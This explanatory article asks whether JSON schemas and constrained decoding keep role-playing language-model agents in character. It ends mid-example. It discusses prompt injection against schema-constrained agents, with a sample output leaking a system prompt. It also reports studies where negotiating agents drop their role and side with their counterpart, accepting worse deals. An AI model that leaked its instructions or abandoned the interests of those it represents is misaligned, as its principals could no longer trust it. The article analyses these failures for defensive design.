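# Do JSON schemas and other constrained output formats keep language-model agents in character?

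## What a JSON schema restricts and what staying in character means

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly calls a large language model, a system trained to continue text, to decide what to say or do next. Developers instruct many agents to play a role, such as a travel clerk, a negotiator, a patient or a game character. Many agents must also answer in a fixed format so that other software can read the answer. The usual format is JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a plain-text notation that stores data as named fields with values.

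An output format restricts punctuation, field names and types of value, but a role consists of other things. Developers often expect the format to help with the role, because an agent that can only fill in named fields seems to have little room to become somebody else. There is some sense in this, since a format does remove possible outputs. Few experiments test output formats and role-keeping together, so most of the evidence bears on one or the other.

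### A schema for a simulated customer

Suppose a shop wants to test its refund agent, and a developer builds another agent to play a customer named Marta. She is a retired bus driver who paid £40 for a kettle that will not switch off. She wants a full refund, writes in short, blunt sentences, and has never seen the shop's internal rules. The developer puts all this in the system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the conversation in the model's input. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* for Claude models recommends setting a role in the system prompt. Older Anthropic documentation said a system prompt could include personality traits, tone, background knowledge and rules.

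The developer also wants each of Marta's turns to arrive as data, with a mood that a program can count and a message that it can pass to the refund agent. That calls for a schema, a formal description of the fields an output must contain and the type of value each may hold:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "mood": { "type": "string", "enum": ["calm", "angry"] },
    "message": { "type": "string" }
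  },
  "required": ["mood", "message"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The `required` line makes both fields compulsory and the last line forbids any others. "Mood" is a closed field: its value must come from a fixed list, which goes by the name of enum. "Message" is a free-text field, and any string will do, from an empty one to a sonnet. An output that satisfies the schema is schema-valid, whatever its content. This one is schema-valid and also sounds like Marta:

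```json
{"mood": "angry", "message": "Kettle won't switch off. I want my forty pounds back."}
```

A developer can narrow a free-text field a little. OpenAI's current guide allows a pattern that the string must match, such as a username that starts with @, and preset formats such as dates and email addresses. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* also allows simple patterns, but not minimum or maximum lengths. All of these rules restrict which letters, digits and symbols can appear and in what order. A pattern can keep digits out of a message, but nobody knows how to write one that accepts the sentences Marta would write and rejects the rest.

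A developer can also put the role into the schema by attaching a description to a field, such as "Marta's words to the shop, in her own voice". These descriptions reach the model and may well help, but they work as instructions, and schema enforcement doesn't cover them. Anthropic's handling of numeric limits shows the difference. Its system doesn't enforce a rule such as "at least 100", so Anthropic's software helpers move the rule from the schema into the field's description and in some cases check the answer afterwards. The system then enforces only that the field is an integer. Changing a description doesn't even require the system to recompile the rules it enforces. A description of Marta's voice is therefore an instruction, just like a sentence about her voice in the prompt.

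### Three strengths of format

In everyday use "JSON output" covers three arrangements that promise very different things.

A requested format is one that the developer asks for in the prompt but does not enforce. How well this works depends heavily on the model. The GDELT Project's *Using Gemini 2.5's Structured Outputs To Enforce Consistent Stable JSON Output* reports that, with some wordings of the prompt, as many as half of the JSON objects from Google's Gemini models were invalid. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives results from the company's own test of complex schemas. Without enforcement, the older gpt-4-0613 scored below 40%, while gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which OpenAI had trained to understand complicated schemas, scored 93%. Those models are long out of date, and Anthropic now tells developers that newer models "can reliably match complex schemas when told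 to", especially if the program retries after a failure. Enforcing a schema therefore probably improves validity less today than it did in 2024.

JSON mode is stronger, but it guarantees at most valid syntax. OpenAI introduced it at its first developer conference, which Crouse (2023), in *OpenAI DevDay*, dates to 6 November 2023. OpenAI promised a "syntactically correct JSON object", which means that the brackets, quotation marks and commas are in order, but promised nothing about which fields the object would contain. The output `{"customer": "Marta", "feelings": 7}` is valid JSON but useless to a program that looks for "mood" and "message". The programmer Simon Willison, in *OpenAI*, a weblog note on the 2024 announcement, wrote that JSON mode had never guaranteed even valid syntax, though in Willison's experience it usually produced it. OpenAI now says that JSON mode produces valid JSON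 except in some edge cases, which the developer's program must detect. Function calling, in which a model returns JSON arguments for a function that the developer has described, dates from June 2023 according to Willison, and originally had the same weakness.

An enforced schema is the strongest arrangement. OpenAI announced its version, Structured Outputs, on 6 August 2024, and turning enforcement on raised gpt-4o-2024-08-06 from 93% to 100% on the company's test. Willison pointed out that open-source tools such as jsonformer and llama.cpp could already enforce a schema for models with downloadable weights, and OpenAI credited several such projects. Anthropic followed with a public beta for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 on 14 November 2025. A later note in Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) dates general availability to 4 February 2026.

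OpenAI now states that a model "will always generate responses that adhere to your supplied JSON Schema", with no missing fields and no invented enum values. Its examples use GPT-5.6, and it also lists the feature for GPT-6. Anthropic offers the feature on all its current models and guarantees compliance "in most cases". Both companies list exceptions, such as refusals and answers that hit a length limit. Both guarantees concern the form of the output. OpenAI warns that Structured Outputs "can still contain mistakes", and in *Structured outputs*, its page for Gemini, Google tells developers to check the values and to plan for outputs that are "schema-compliant but semantically incorrect". None of the three companies promises that a schema will keep a model in character.

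### How enforcement works

An enforced schema guarantees only the form of the output, and the way it is enforced explains why. A language model produces text as a series of tokens, which are short pieces, often a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program running the model draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Without an enforced schema, the program can draw any token, including a curly brace where one would make the JSON invalid.

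Constrained decoding is generation in which every token that would break the schema gets probability zero. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, set out the general procedure. Before each draw, a separate piece of software takes the text so far and checks, for every token in the vocabulary, whether adding that token would still satisfy the constraints. It returns a mask, a list with a one for each token that passes and a zero for each that fails. The program sets the probability of the failing tokens to zero and draws from what remains. The model itself does not change. If $p(t)$ is the probability that the model gave to token $t$, and $V$ is the set of tokens permitted at this step, the new probability is

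$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{s \in V} p(s)} \quad \text{if } t \in V, \qquad p'(t) = 0 \quad \text{otherwise.}$$

The division makes the surviving probabilities add up to one again.

$V$ changes as the output grows. In OpenAI's example, a schema with a single field called "value", an opening brace is valid at the start but not after `{"val`. To keep track, OpenAI converts each schema in advance into a grammar, a set of rules from which the software can work out the valid next tokens at any point. In Marta's case, the mask leaves almost no choice through the opening brace, the field name "mood" and the colon, then allows a choice of two words, then fixes the punctuation and the field name "message". The message itself is prose, the part of the output where a role mostly shows, and the mask hardly restricts it. The model may write any words in any order until it closes the quotation, subject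 only to JSON's rules for writing special characters.

The mask does affect content in the closed field. Suppose the conversation has just begun and nothing in it indicates Marta's mood. The output so far is `{"mood": "`, and we assume for simplicity that each option is a single token. The model assigns most of its probability to a token that would begin the phrase "I cannot tell".

| Next token | Probability before masking | Permitted? | Probability after masking |
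|---|---|---|---|
| start of "I cannot tell" | 0.70 | no | 0 |
| "calm" | 0.18 | yes | 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.60 |
| "angry" | 0.12 | yes | 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.40 |

The permitted tokens had a combined probability of 0.30, so each of their probabilities is divided by 0.30. "Calm" is still one and a half times as likely as "angry", so masking has added no information about Marta, but it has removed the most likely answer. The finished record will read "calm" or "angry", and nothing in the JSON will show that the model had put 70% of its probability on declining to choose.

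The record also doesn't show how much probability the mask removed. If the model had given 0.995 to "I cannot tell", 0.003 to "calm" and 0.002 to "angry", the masked probabilities would again be 0.60 and 0.40. A developer who counts moods over a thousand runs would get the same chart whether the model leaned slightly towards declining or almost always declined. Adding "unclear" to the list would show the difference.

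A forced choice in one field can also affect the fields after it. OpenAI's models produce fields in the order the schema lists them, and Anthropic's do the same except that required fields come before optional ones. "Mood" therefore comes first here, and the model has already written "calm" when it generates the message. This presumably makes a mild message more likely, even though "calm" was only the better of two poor options.

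Masks can improve content in some tasks. Maninger and colleagues had language models write code that calls web services, and derived the constraints from each service's official specification. The constraints eliminated illegal addresses, methods and arguments. On one of their two datasets, the share of fully correct calls also rose by an average of 209% in one setting and 143% in another, compared with the same models without constraints. In that task, the specification contains much of the right answer, so ruling out what it forbids leaves a better set of candidates. By contrast, a list of two moods specifies very little of Marta's character, and an unrestricted string specifies none of it.

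When an agent uses a schema, Anthropic automatically adds a system prompt that explains the expected format, so the model's input changes along with the mask. If the agent plays its role differently with a schema than without one, either change could be the cause. For models that write out reasoning before they answer, Anthropic noted in its 2025 beta documentation that the grammar applies to the direct output and leaves the reasoning free. The model may therefore conclude in its reasoning that the customer's mood is impossible to judge, and the field will still contain "calm" or "angry".

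### Four tests of being in character

Anthropic's *Increase output consistency* covers JSON and templates under one heading and role under another, "Keep Claude in character". Under the second heading, it recommends only prompting techniques, such as defining the role and personality in the system prompt and listing common situations with the expected responses. An older page, *Keep Claude in character*, said that Claude may "slip out of character", particularly in long conversations. Neither page defines what counts as slipping.

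A definition of "in character" should be specific enough that two people applying it to the same message mostly agree. An output is in character when its voice, identity, interests and knowledge are consistent with the assigned role. Each output below fully satisfies Marta's schema but fails one of these four criteria.

| Test | What it asks | A schema-valid output that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Does it sound like the role? | `{"mood": "angry", "message": "I wish to express my profound dissatisfaction with this appliance and respectfully request reimbursement of £40."}` |
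| Identity | Does it speak as the role? | `{"mood": "calm", "message": "I'm an AI. I never bought a kettle."}` |
| Interests | Does it pursue what the role wants? | `{"mood": "calm", "message": "Keep the forty pounds. You've got a shop to run."}` |
| Knowledge | Does it use only what the role could know? | `{"mood": "angry", "message": "Your rule 7B lets you refund fifty without asking the manager."}` |

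The stiff letter gets Marta's identity and request right, but a blunt retired bus driver would not write that way. The next output is blunt, but the speaker is no longer a retired bus driver. Readers are most likely to miss the failure in the offer to let the shop keep the money, because the offer is short, polite and plausible, and only someone who remembers what Marta came for will notice that she has given it up. The line about rule 7B is a strong argument, but it relies on the shop's internal rules, which Marta would not know.

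Voice takes the most judgement to assess and identity the least, at least when the message announces a different speaker as plainly as this one does. Interests require some care because a character may reasonably compromise. If Marta takes £35 after a long argument, whether she has left her role depends on how firmly the developer fixed her demand. A character can also fail the knowledge test by knowing too little rather than too much, as Marta would if she forgot what she had paid. None of the tests measures whether an output is pleasant or correct, so Marta can be rude, and wrong about consumer law, without leaving her role.

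A closed field can also be out of character. If the system prompt makes Marta furious and the output gives her mood as "calm", the schema allows the value, but it is wrong for her. Because "mood" accepts only two words, the only possible error is choosing the wrong one, and the field can't contain a statement that Marta is an AI.

### What counts as a leak

A leak is content in a schema-valid field that the developer did not intend the field to carry. For example, if one of Marta's messages ends with "I hope this helps!", a stock phrase of a customer-service assistant, that phrase is a leak because the developer meant the field to hold only Marta's words. A leak in this sense need not reveal anything confidential, cause harm, or involve a plan or motive on the model's part.

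Leaks and failures of character overlap but are not the same. All four failing messages in the table are leaks, given what the "message" field is for. But a leak is not always a failed attempt to speak in the role. A note such as "(push harder on the refund next turn)" in the same field is planning, possibly good planning, written where the refund agent will read it.

The definition depends on what the designer intended each field to hold, so the same words can be a leak in one field and proper content in another. One example in OpenAI's 2024 announcement is a schema with one field for the steps of the model's reasoning and another for the answer. If Marta's developer added a field for planning, the note about pushing harder would belong there. The new field and the existing one would both be free text, so the schema would accept the note in either.

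## Does valid form imply controlled content?

The hope that a schema will hold an agent to its role rests on an argument with two premises:

1. Every output satisfies the schema.
2. The schema excludes every out-of-character output.

If both are true, every output is in character. Developers rarely write this argument out, but a similar one appears in computer security. *Building Safer AI Agents with Structured Outputs*, an article from the software-security company Snyk, discusses prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent will read. It argues that with an enforced schema, "injected instructions fail because they don't fit the structure". The article states this view clearly but offers no experiment to support it.

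Snyk's example is an agent that sorts customer feedback. Its schema has a "sentiment" field with three permitted values, a "confidence" field for a number, and a "category" field that accepts any string. According to Snyk, the worst outcome is that the agent classifies the attack as negative spam. This is correct for the sentiment field, because an attacker who controls every word the model reads can still get only "positive", "negative" or "neutral" out of it. Marta's "mood" field is protected in the same way.

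The category field is different, because this output also satisfies Snyk's schema:

```json
{"sentiment": "negative", "category": "My instructions begin: You are a feedback agent for", "confidence": 0.9}
```

Whether a model would write this depends on the model and the attack, but the schema does not prevent it. Snyk concedes that an output can pass validation and still be semantically incorrect, which is enough to refute the general claim that valid form implies controlled content.

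### Does every output satisfy the schema?

Nearly every output matches its schema when a current system enforces it, and a program can easily spot most exceptions. For example, a model that reaches its token limit may stop mid-sentence, as in `{"mood": "angry", "message": "Kettle won't`. OpenAI marks such an answer as cut off by length, and uses a different mark when a content filter cuts it off.

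Safety refusals also fall outside the schema. OpenAI returns them in a separate "refusal" field, and its 2024 announcement shows one that reads "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request." This sounds like the default assistant (the identity and manner a model shows when nobody assigns it another role), not like Marta. But the developer's program can recognise the refusal and keep it out of the conversation, so this exception does little harm.

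Rules that a provider doesn't enforce are harder to deal with. OpenAI returns an error if a schema uses one, so the developer finds out at once. Databricks's documentation on structured outputs lists `maxLength`, which limits a string's length, among the rules that its model services do not enforce. A developer who uses it there to cap Marta's messages at 80 characters may still receive a message of 300 characters.

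The software can also malfunction. In *Structured output*, a 2026 post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user of GPT-5.4 describes receiving the same JSON text twice in one answer, which was marked as having ended normally. We can't tell from one user's report how often this happens.

In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) enforced a JSON format on ten downloadable models in a letter puzzle. The share of outputs that parsed ranged from 93.8% to 100% across the models and was lowest for the largest, Qwen3.5-27B. The outputs that didn't parse were probably unfinished objects, since masking invalid tokens can't make a model finish before its output limit.

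A program can catch all these failures by checking each output against the full schema and discarding or retrying any that fail. The first premise then holds for every remaining output, so the argument depends on whether the schema excludes out-of-character output.

### How much a field can hold

Information theory offers a way to compare fields. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A field with $k$ permitted values can carry at most $\log_2 k$ bits, and a text of $n$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens can carry at most $n \log_2 V$ bits. For a closed field with four values and a free-text field of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, this gives

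$$\log_2 4 = 2 \text{ bits}, \qquad 100 \times \log_2 100{,}000 \approx 1{,}660 \text{ bits}.$$

Marta's mood carries at most one bit. OpenAI allows 1,000 enum values across a whole schema, so a single closed field that used all of them would carry only about 10 bits.

The figure of 1,660 bits is an upper limit, because most of the $10^{500}$ possible token sequences are gibberish and JSON's rules on special characters forbid a few more. But even if only four tokens were plausible at each step, a hundred tokens would still carry 200 bits, a hundred times as much as the four-value field.

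Capacity measures only how much a field can hold, and a model may fill a large field well every time. But the second premise claims that no out-of-character output satisfies the schema, so one counterexample refutes it. The stiff letter and the line about rule 7B are both counterexamples. The capacity calculation shows why a developer can't repair the premise by excluding bad messages one at a time.

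Banning telltale words doesn't work well either. Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to classify film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative", then masked both words and permitted ten substitutes, such as "Impressive" and "Disappointing". Accuracy was between 81.6% and 94.8% when the models could use only the original labels, and between 76.0% and 85.8% with the substitutes, so the models could still express most of their judgements. Nguyen and colleagues find this promising for content filtering, since a model can give its intended answer without the prohibited words. But it is a problem for a developer who wants to remove the meaning as well, because a model can say "I'm an AI" in far more than ten other ways.

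Anecdotal reports from users of current models describe unintended text in free-text fields. *Responses API + Structured Outputs (gpt-5.6-luna)*, another 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, describes stray foreign characters and scraps of the model's reasoning just before the closing quotation mark. The JSON was always schema-valid, so the text went straight into the user's application. The same requests through OpenAI's older interface did not produce the stray text, which suggests a fault in the service rather than in the schema. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro JSON responses contain only "string" or sections of prompt*, a user of Google's model reports that over half of the calls returned schema-valid fields containing the literal word "string" or pieces of the prompt.

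### When valid form does guarantee content

Limiting an output to a few options doesn't guarantee the right choice. A field that allows only "calm" or "furious" can still label a furious customer calm. A constraint guarantees a correct output only if it includes everything that makes the output correct. One recent experiment covers almost the full range of how much of this a constraint can include.

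*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) presents a method that guarantees every output satisfies a given constraint. The method is for diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. Dang and Ermon tested it on Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, with tasks that differed greatly in how much the constraint covered.

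In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The constraint required correct arithmetic, permitted numbers and a final result equal to the target. Those requirements make up the whole task, so valid form implies correct content here, and Dream's accuracy rose from 53.6% to 100%.

In four-by-four Sudoku, the constraint preserved the grid and the digits already filled in, but it didn't enforce the rules for rows, columns and boxes, which would have required exponentially more states. Accuracy rose from 36.4% to 92.4%. In calls to software tools, the constraint covered the function's name, its arguments and their types. On one set of real user requests in JSON, Dream's accuracy rose from 63.9% to 71.5%, so more than a quarter of the constrained calls were still wrong despite being valid.

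One of those errors occurred in a closed field. A user asked for an air conditioner to be set to cool mode but gave no fan speed. The model chose "HIGH" from a list of low, medium and high, but the reference answer was medium. It also added a target temperature of 24, which the user had not requested. In another case, the model omitted the city and county from a sales-tax request, although the user had named San Francisco. The schema made both arguments optional.

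A constraint that guaranteed that Marta stayed in character would have to resemble the one for Countdown, and nobody knows how to write one like that for her messages.

### Scoring form and content separately

Two other studies from 2026 score validity and correctness separately on small language models.

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Each model attempted 14 tasks, such as extracting data from a receipt, without constraints and with each of two constrained-decoding programs, Outlines and XGrammar. Without constraints, the models produced schema-valid output on 78.6% to 100% of the tasks. With either program, all five reached 100%.

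Content usually improved too. Two models had written prices on the receipt as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema called for a number. Once the mask ruled out the quotation mark and the currency sign, the models wrote the right numbers, and their content scores on that task went from 0 to 1. But another task required two function calls, one to search the web and one to send an email. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, made only the search call with or without constraints, and the schema accepted this because it required at least one call.

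Under XGrammar, Llama-3.2-1B made both calls and scored a perfect 1.000 for choosing the right functions and supplying every required argument, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." This is probably the study's most instructive result for agents with roles. The email body, like Marta's message, is a free-text field, and the scoring checked only that it was present. With 14 hand-made tasks, each task accounts for about 7 percentage points, so the examples are more informative than the percentages.

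*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) found a worse result with a larger sample. Three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters each answered 1,000 puzzles, on tasks such as simple arithmetic, logic and object tracking, in five output modes. When the format was only requested, 61.5% of outputs were schema-valid and 19.7% of answers were correct. When a schema was enforced, 100% were valid and 11.0% were correct. Many correct answers in the requested format were malformed, so the share a program could use barely changed, from 12.0% to 11.0%. But errors became much harder to detect, because outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

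In Ray's second test, Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every output was valid, both when the format was requested and when a schema enforced it, so malformed output can't explain the difference in accuracy. With the requested format, 91.5% of entries were correct, compared with 48.0% under the enforced schema. Of the 104 errors under the schema, 102 had only the duration wrong. In one, a request for a 30-minute meeting with Leo became a 180-minute entry, which a calendar program would have accepted.

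Even in Ray's data, the results differed between models. SmolLM2-1.7B, one of the three models in the main test, gave more correct answers with the schema because it was so bad at following a requested format.

| Test | Model | Valid, without and with enforcement | Correct, without and with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chavan, 14 tasks, XGrammar | Llama-3.2-1B | 78.6% → 100% | 77.1% → 98.6% |
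| Ray, puzzles | three models under 2 billion parameters | 61.5% → 100% | 19.7% → 11.0% |
| Ray, calendar | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% → 100% | 91.5% → 48.0% |
| Dang and Ermon, tool calls | Dream-7B | 86.7% → 100% | 63.9% → 71.5% |
| Dang and Ermon, Countdown | Dream-7B | 53.6% → 100% | 53.6% → 100% |

When a program enforces the format, validity is 100% in every row, but correctness ranges from 11% to 100%. Readers can therefore infer little about whether an output is correct from its validity unless they also know what the constraint contains. All of these models are small by the standards of late 2026. Larger models make fewer mistakes, and the best current ones would presumably book Leo's meeting correctly, but the same schema would still allow the same mistakes.

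### Do formats harm reasoning?

Ray's results add to a debate that began in 2024. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that strict formats could hinder reasoning tasks but help classification, where they narrow the choice of answers. Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean*, written for .txt, a company that develops structured-generation software and so has an interest in the answer. Kurt showed that the comparison had used different prompts. One prompt for the JSON condition included the words "must use the tool" but did not name a tool or mention JSON. With better prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored slightly higher with structure than without on all three disputed tasks, for example 77% against 73% on a puzzle about the last letters of names.

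The exchange mixed up asking for a format in the prompt and enforcing it with a mask, which a developer does at the same time. More recent work separates the two.

Nguyen and colleagues examined the mask. They prove that, with the prompt and any earlier reasoning held fixed, masking can't make a correct answer less likely as long as the constraint permits that answer. The proof extends the masking formula from one token to a whole answer. Let $P(Y)$ be the probability of an answer $Y$ without the mask, and let $Z_t$ be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step $t$ along that answer. Masking divides by $Z_t$ at every step, so

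$$P_{\text{masked}}(Y) = \frac{P(Y)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \geq P(Y),$$

because no $Z_t$ is greater than 1. If an answer has three tokens, a probability of 0.36, and permitted totals of 0.9, 1 and 0.8 along the way, masking raises its probability to 0.36 / 0.72 = 0.50.

Their experiments support this. With prompt and format held constant, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding on grade-school mathematics and on puzzles that ask for the last letters of names. The size of the gain depended on how the constraint restricted the answer. Llama3-8B solved 53.6% of the four-name puzzles when it reasoned freely and then answered in JSON. Enforcing the JSON format with a free-text answer left that score unchanged, while requiring the answer to be four letters raised it to 71.0%. Marta's message field resembles the free-text version, which produced no gain.

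This makes Ray's calendar result puzzling. If every entry in the requested format was schema-valid, a mask that permitted all valid entries should not have lowered accuracy under the same prompt. The mask may have been narrower than the schema, because decoding software often fixes the order of fields or the spacing between them, which a schema checker ignores. The prompts or the software running the model may also have differed. Ray warns that such results depend on the whole system, and SmolLM2's accuracy changed when Ray switched to another decoding program.

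*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested whether asking for a format in the prompt, without constrained decoding, lowers accuracy. It compared ordinary step-by-step answers with answers in a long JSON structure that the prompt described in 1,774 characters. On hard competition mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% in prose and 88.7% in JSON. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, and GPT-4o-mini from 62.3% to 34.3%.

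Much of Haiku's loss came from running out of tokens, which happened in 49% of its JSON answers. With four times the allowance, it recovered to 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini never ran out, and extra tokens didn't help it. Fan also tested an equally detailed prompt that asked for the same analysis in prose. GPT-4o-mini scored 53.7% with it, so the length of the instructions explains only part of its loss. Fan suggests that formatting and reasoning compete for the same limited ability, and that stronger models have enough for both. Letting the weaker models reason first and format afterwards supports this, since it recovered 80% to 87% of what they had lost.

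Even strong models may lose some accuracy when the task is hard enough. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% on 133 competition problems when answering in prose and 91.0% in JSON, although a difference of seven problems could easily be chance. The finding that Sonnet loses no accuracy is also a little less secure than the headline figures suggest. When Fan later repeated Sonnet's test with the long format, it scored 60% and 63%, which Fan attributes to changes in the company's service.

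The two newer studies are compatible. Asking a model, especially a weak one, to reason inside an elaborate format can make it reason worse, but the mask by itself does no damage when it permits the right answer. A short format with room for reasoning seems to do little harm. In Fan's test, Haiku scored 90.3% using a JSON object with one field for reasoning and one for the answer.

These results all concern whether answers were correct. Some of the prompts assigned a role, but nobody scored whether the output fit it. Nguyen and colleagues told their models to be a maths tutor, and Ray's model was a calendar assistant. If keeping a voice competes with formatting, as reasoning seems to, an elaborate schema might make a weak model drop its character sooner. That is a guess, and keeping a voice may well be easier than producing a proof.

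### What a format might still do

Nguyen and colleagues apply the inequality only to correct answers, but it holds for every output the schema permits. If "I'm an AI. I never bought a kettle." can appear in Marta's message field, masking makes that exact output at least as likely as it was before. Masking reduces out-of-character output only by removing outputs that break the schema, such as a plain-text apology with no JSON.

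The total can therefore rise or fall. In an imaginary example, two agents have the same prompt before and after masking, and the mask matters only at the first token, where it forces an opening brace.

| Output | Agent A, no mask | Agent A, mask | Agent B, no mask | Agent B, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON, in character | 60% | 86% | 40% | 80% |
| JSON, out of character | 10% | 14% | 10% | 20% |
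| Plain text, in character | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Plain text, out of character | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All out of character | 40% | 14% | 10% | 20% |

Agent A tends to abandon the format and the role together, so the schema helps it greatly. Agent B often breaks the format while staying in character as Marta, and the schema doubles its failure rate. With the schema, leaks inside the message field become more common for both agents.

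A format can also make those leaks rarer, but only by changing what the model is inclined to write before any mask applies. A field called "message", a description that mentions Marta's own voice, or an added instruction about the format might each make the model more likely to write as Marta. Each might equally make it more likely to write as a program filling in a form. So a format may make leaks rarer, but it doesn't exclude them. Running a particular agent with and without the format and counting the leaks would show whether the format reduces them for that agent.

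## Can a required role field hold an agent to its role?

*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Salesforce, is still the most direct test of whether a schema helps an agent keep its role. The researchers set pairs of agents to bargain with each other and counted how often one abandoned its role and spoke as its partner, which they call echoing. When they required agents to state their role in one field before writing a message in the next, the rate fell to about 9%. For the models that actually used the field, the fall was probably much smaller than the difference between that figure and the rates of up to 70% mentioned in the abstract.

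### Two agents with private goals

In the hotel version of the experiment, one agent plays a customer and the other works for the hotel. Each has a system prompt with its identity, its instructions and a private scoring rule. In the published customer prompt, the customer is told to get a king bed and Wi-Fi for one night, at no more than $150. The customer gains a point for every dollar below that limit, loses a point for every dollar above it, and gains three points for an extra such as late checkout. The hotel agent gets ten points for completing a booking and a tenth of a point for each dollar of added profit. The agents exchange only messages, so neither sees the other's score, reasoning or software tools.

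Two other domains, car sales and supply-chain purchasing, also put a buyer against a seller. In a fourth, a patient consults a doctor and no money is involved. Each of 22 versions of the customer or patient faced three versions of the other agent, for a total of 66 configurations and more than 2,500 conversations. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, all old by late 2026. GPT-4o also served as an LLM judge, a model that scores other models' outputs, and agreed with human reviewers on 91% of a sample.

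In one transcript, Gemini 2.5 Flash plays a customer and GPT-4o plays a hotel agent. The hotel agent offers to add late checkout to Room 103 for $20, which brings the price to $160, and asks whether to go ahead. The customer replies that it has saved the offer "for you", reads back the room and the price, and adds, "Is there anything else I can assist you with today". The customer never accepts the offer as a customer would, but the hotel agent books the room at $160 anyway.

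If this customer had the published limit of $150, the switch also left it 17 points worse off. The same room without late checkout was $140, worth ten points for price. At $160 the customer loses ten points for price and gains three for the late checkout, for a net score of minus seven. The reply therefore fails three of the tests set for Marta: voice, identity and interests.

A count of echoes measures role failures, which don't always hurt the agent that echoes. In a car sale, the dealer asked $500 for a backup camera on top of the $35,500 price. The buyer, played by Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered as if it were the dealer, included the camera for free and set the total at $35,000. The dealer agreed, so the buyer got a $1,000 discount.

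### How often agents switched sides

The rates depended heavily on the model playing the customer.

| Customer's model | Conversations with echoing, three sales domains |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73%, depending on the domain |
| GPT-4o | 58% in car sales, 25% in hotels, 17% in supply chain |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 | about 43 percentage points between domains |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% |
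| GPT-5 | 2–10% |

In the medical domain, echoing appeared in 2% of conversations with GPT-5, 15% to 18% with the Gemini models, 30% with Llama-3.1-8B, and none with the other models. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the clear difference in authority between doctor and patient helps the agents keep their roles. The figures for single domains are rough, because 2,500 conversations spread over 66 configurations and four domains leave only nine or ten per configuration in each domain.

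Customers switched sides more often than sellers did, possibly because developers mostly train models to serve customers and seldom to be them.

Reasoning helped only slightly. Models that reasoned before answering echoed in 32.8% of conversations on average, compared with 37.7% for those that did not, and raising the reasoning effort from low to high made no difference.

The experiment also used three versions of the customer's identity. The first only named the role. The second told the agent to act as someone who needs a room and wants good value. The third added that the agent represented only the customer and was not responsible for the hotel's revenue. Gemini 2.5 Flash's echoing rate stayed between 64% and 73% with all three, while some other models improved modestly. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that thin role descriptions don't explain echoing.

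That conclusion is a little too strong, because the rest of the prompt stayed the same and parts of it suit a seller better than a buyer. It told the customer that it had "flexibility in pricing and room assignments", that it should "increase the value for the booking", and that its score determined its commission. The role's name, "customer agent", also sounds like somebody who serves customers. A model could reasonably infer from this that it worked for the hotel. GPT-5 rarely made the mistake in any domain, so the wording can't be the whole explanation, but a fourth version without those lines would have been a useful check.

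### Late in the conversation

In conversations that contained echoing, it began at turn 7.6 of 9.6 on average, so the switch tended to come near the end. Shekkizhar and colleagues think the model's attention to its original instructions may fade as the conversation gets longer.

The stage of the deal could also explain the timing. Deals close at the end, and confirming a booking is the seller's job. In another hotel transcript, the customer accepts a price of $140 and the hotel agent confirms the reservation. The customer, played by Gemini 2.5 Pro, then confirms the reservation back to the hotel and adds, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!" Length and stage advance together in a negotiation, so turn numbers can't separate the two explanations. The few echoes from GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 came earlier, around turns three and four, which makes the timing harder to explain.

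Research on persona drift, a gradual move away from an established identity or manner, also suggests that drift depends on more than conversation length. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B, talking to itself, drifted significantly within eight rounds. Two newer studies examined the default assistant's manner rather than an assigned role. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of three downloadable models and found drift most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy, while coding conversations were generally stable. But *ContextEcho* (2026) found substantial drift in long coding sessions for some models. A few drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all.

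*ContextEcho* also found that compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter summary, did not reliably reset the drift. If length alone caused the drift, a shorter history should have helped more. A summary may preserve the tone the conversation had already reached.

The agents in the Salesforce experiment completed 93% of their conversations. Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that a developer who checked only whether bookings went through would have thought the system was working well. But they looked for echoing only in the completed conversations, so we can't use the 93% figure to determine whether echoing makes a negotiation more likely to break down.

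### The role field

The remedy was a schema with two free-text fields. In the notation used for Marta, it looks like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "role": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "Short description of the agent's identity or role"
    },
    "message": {
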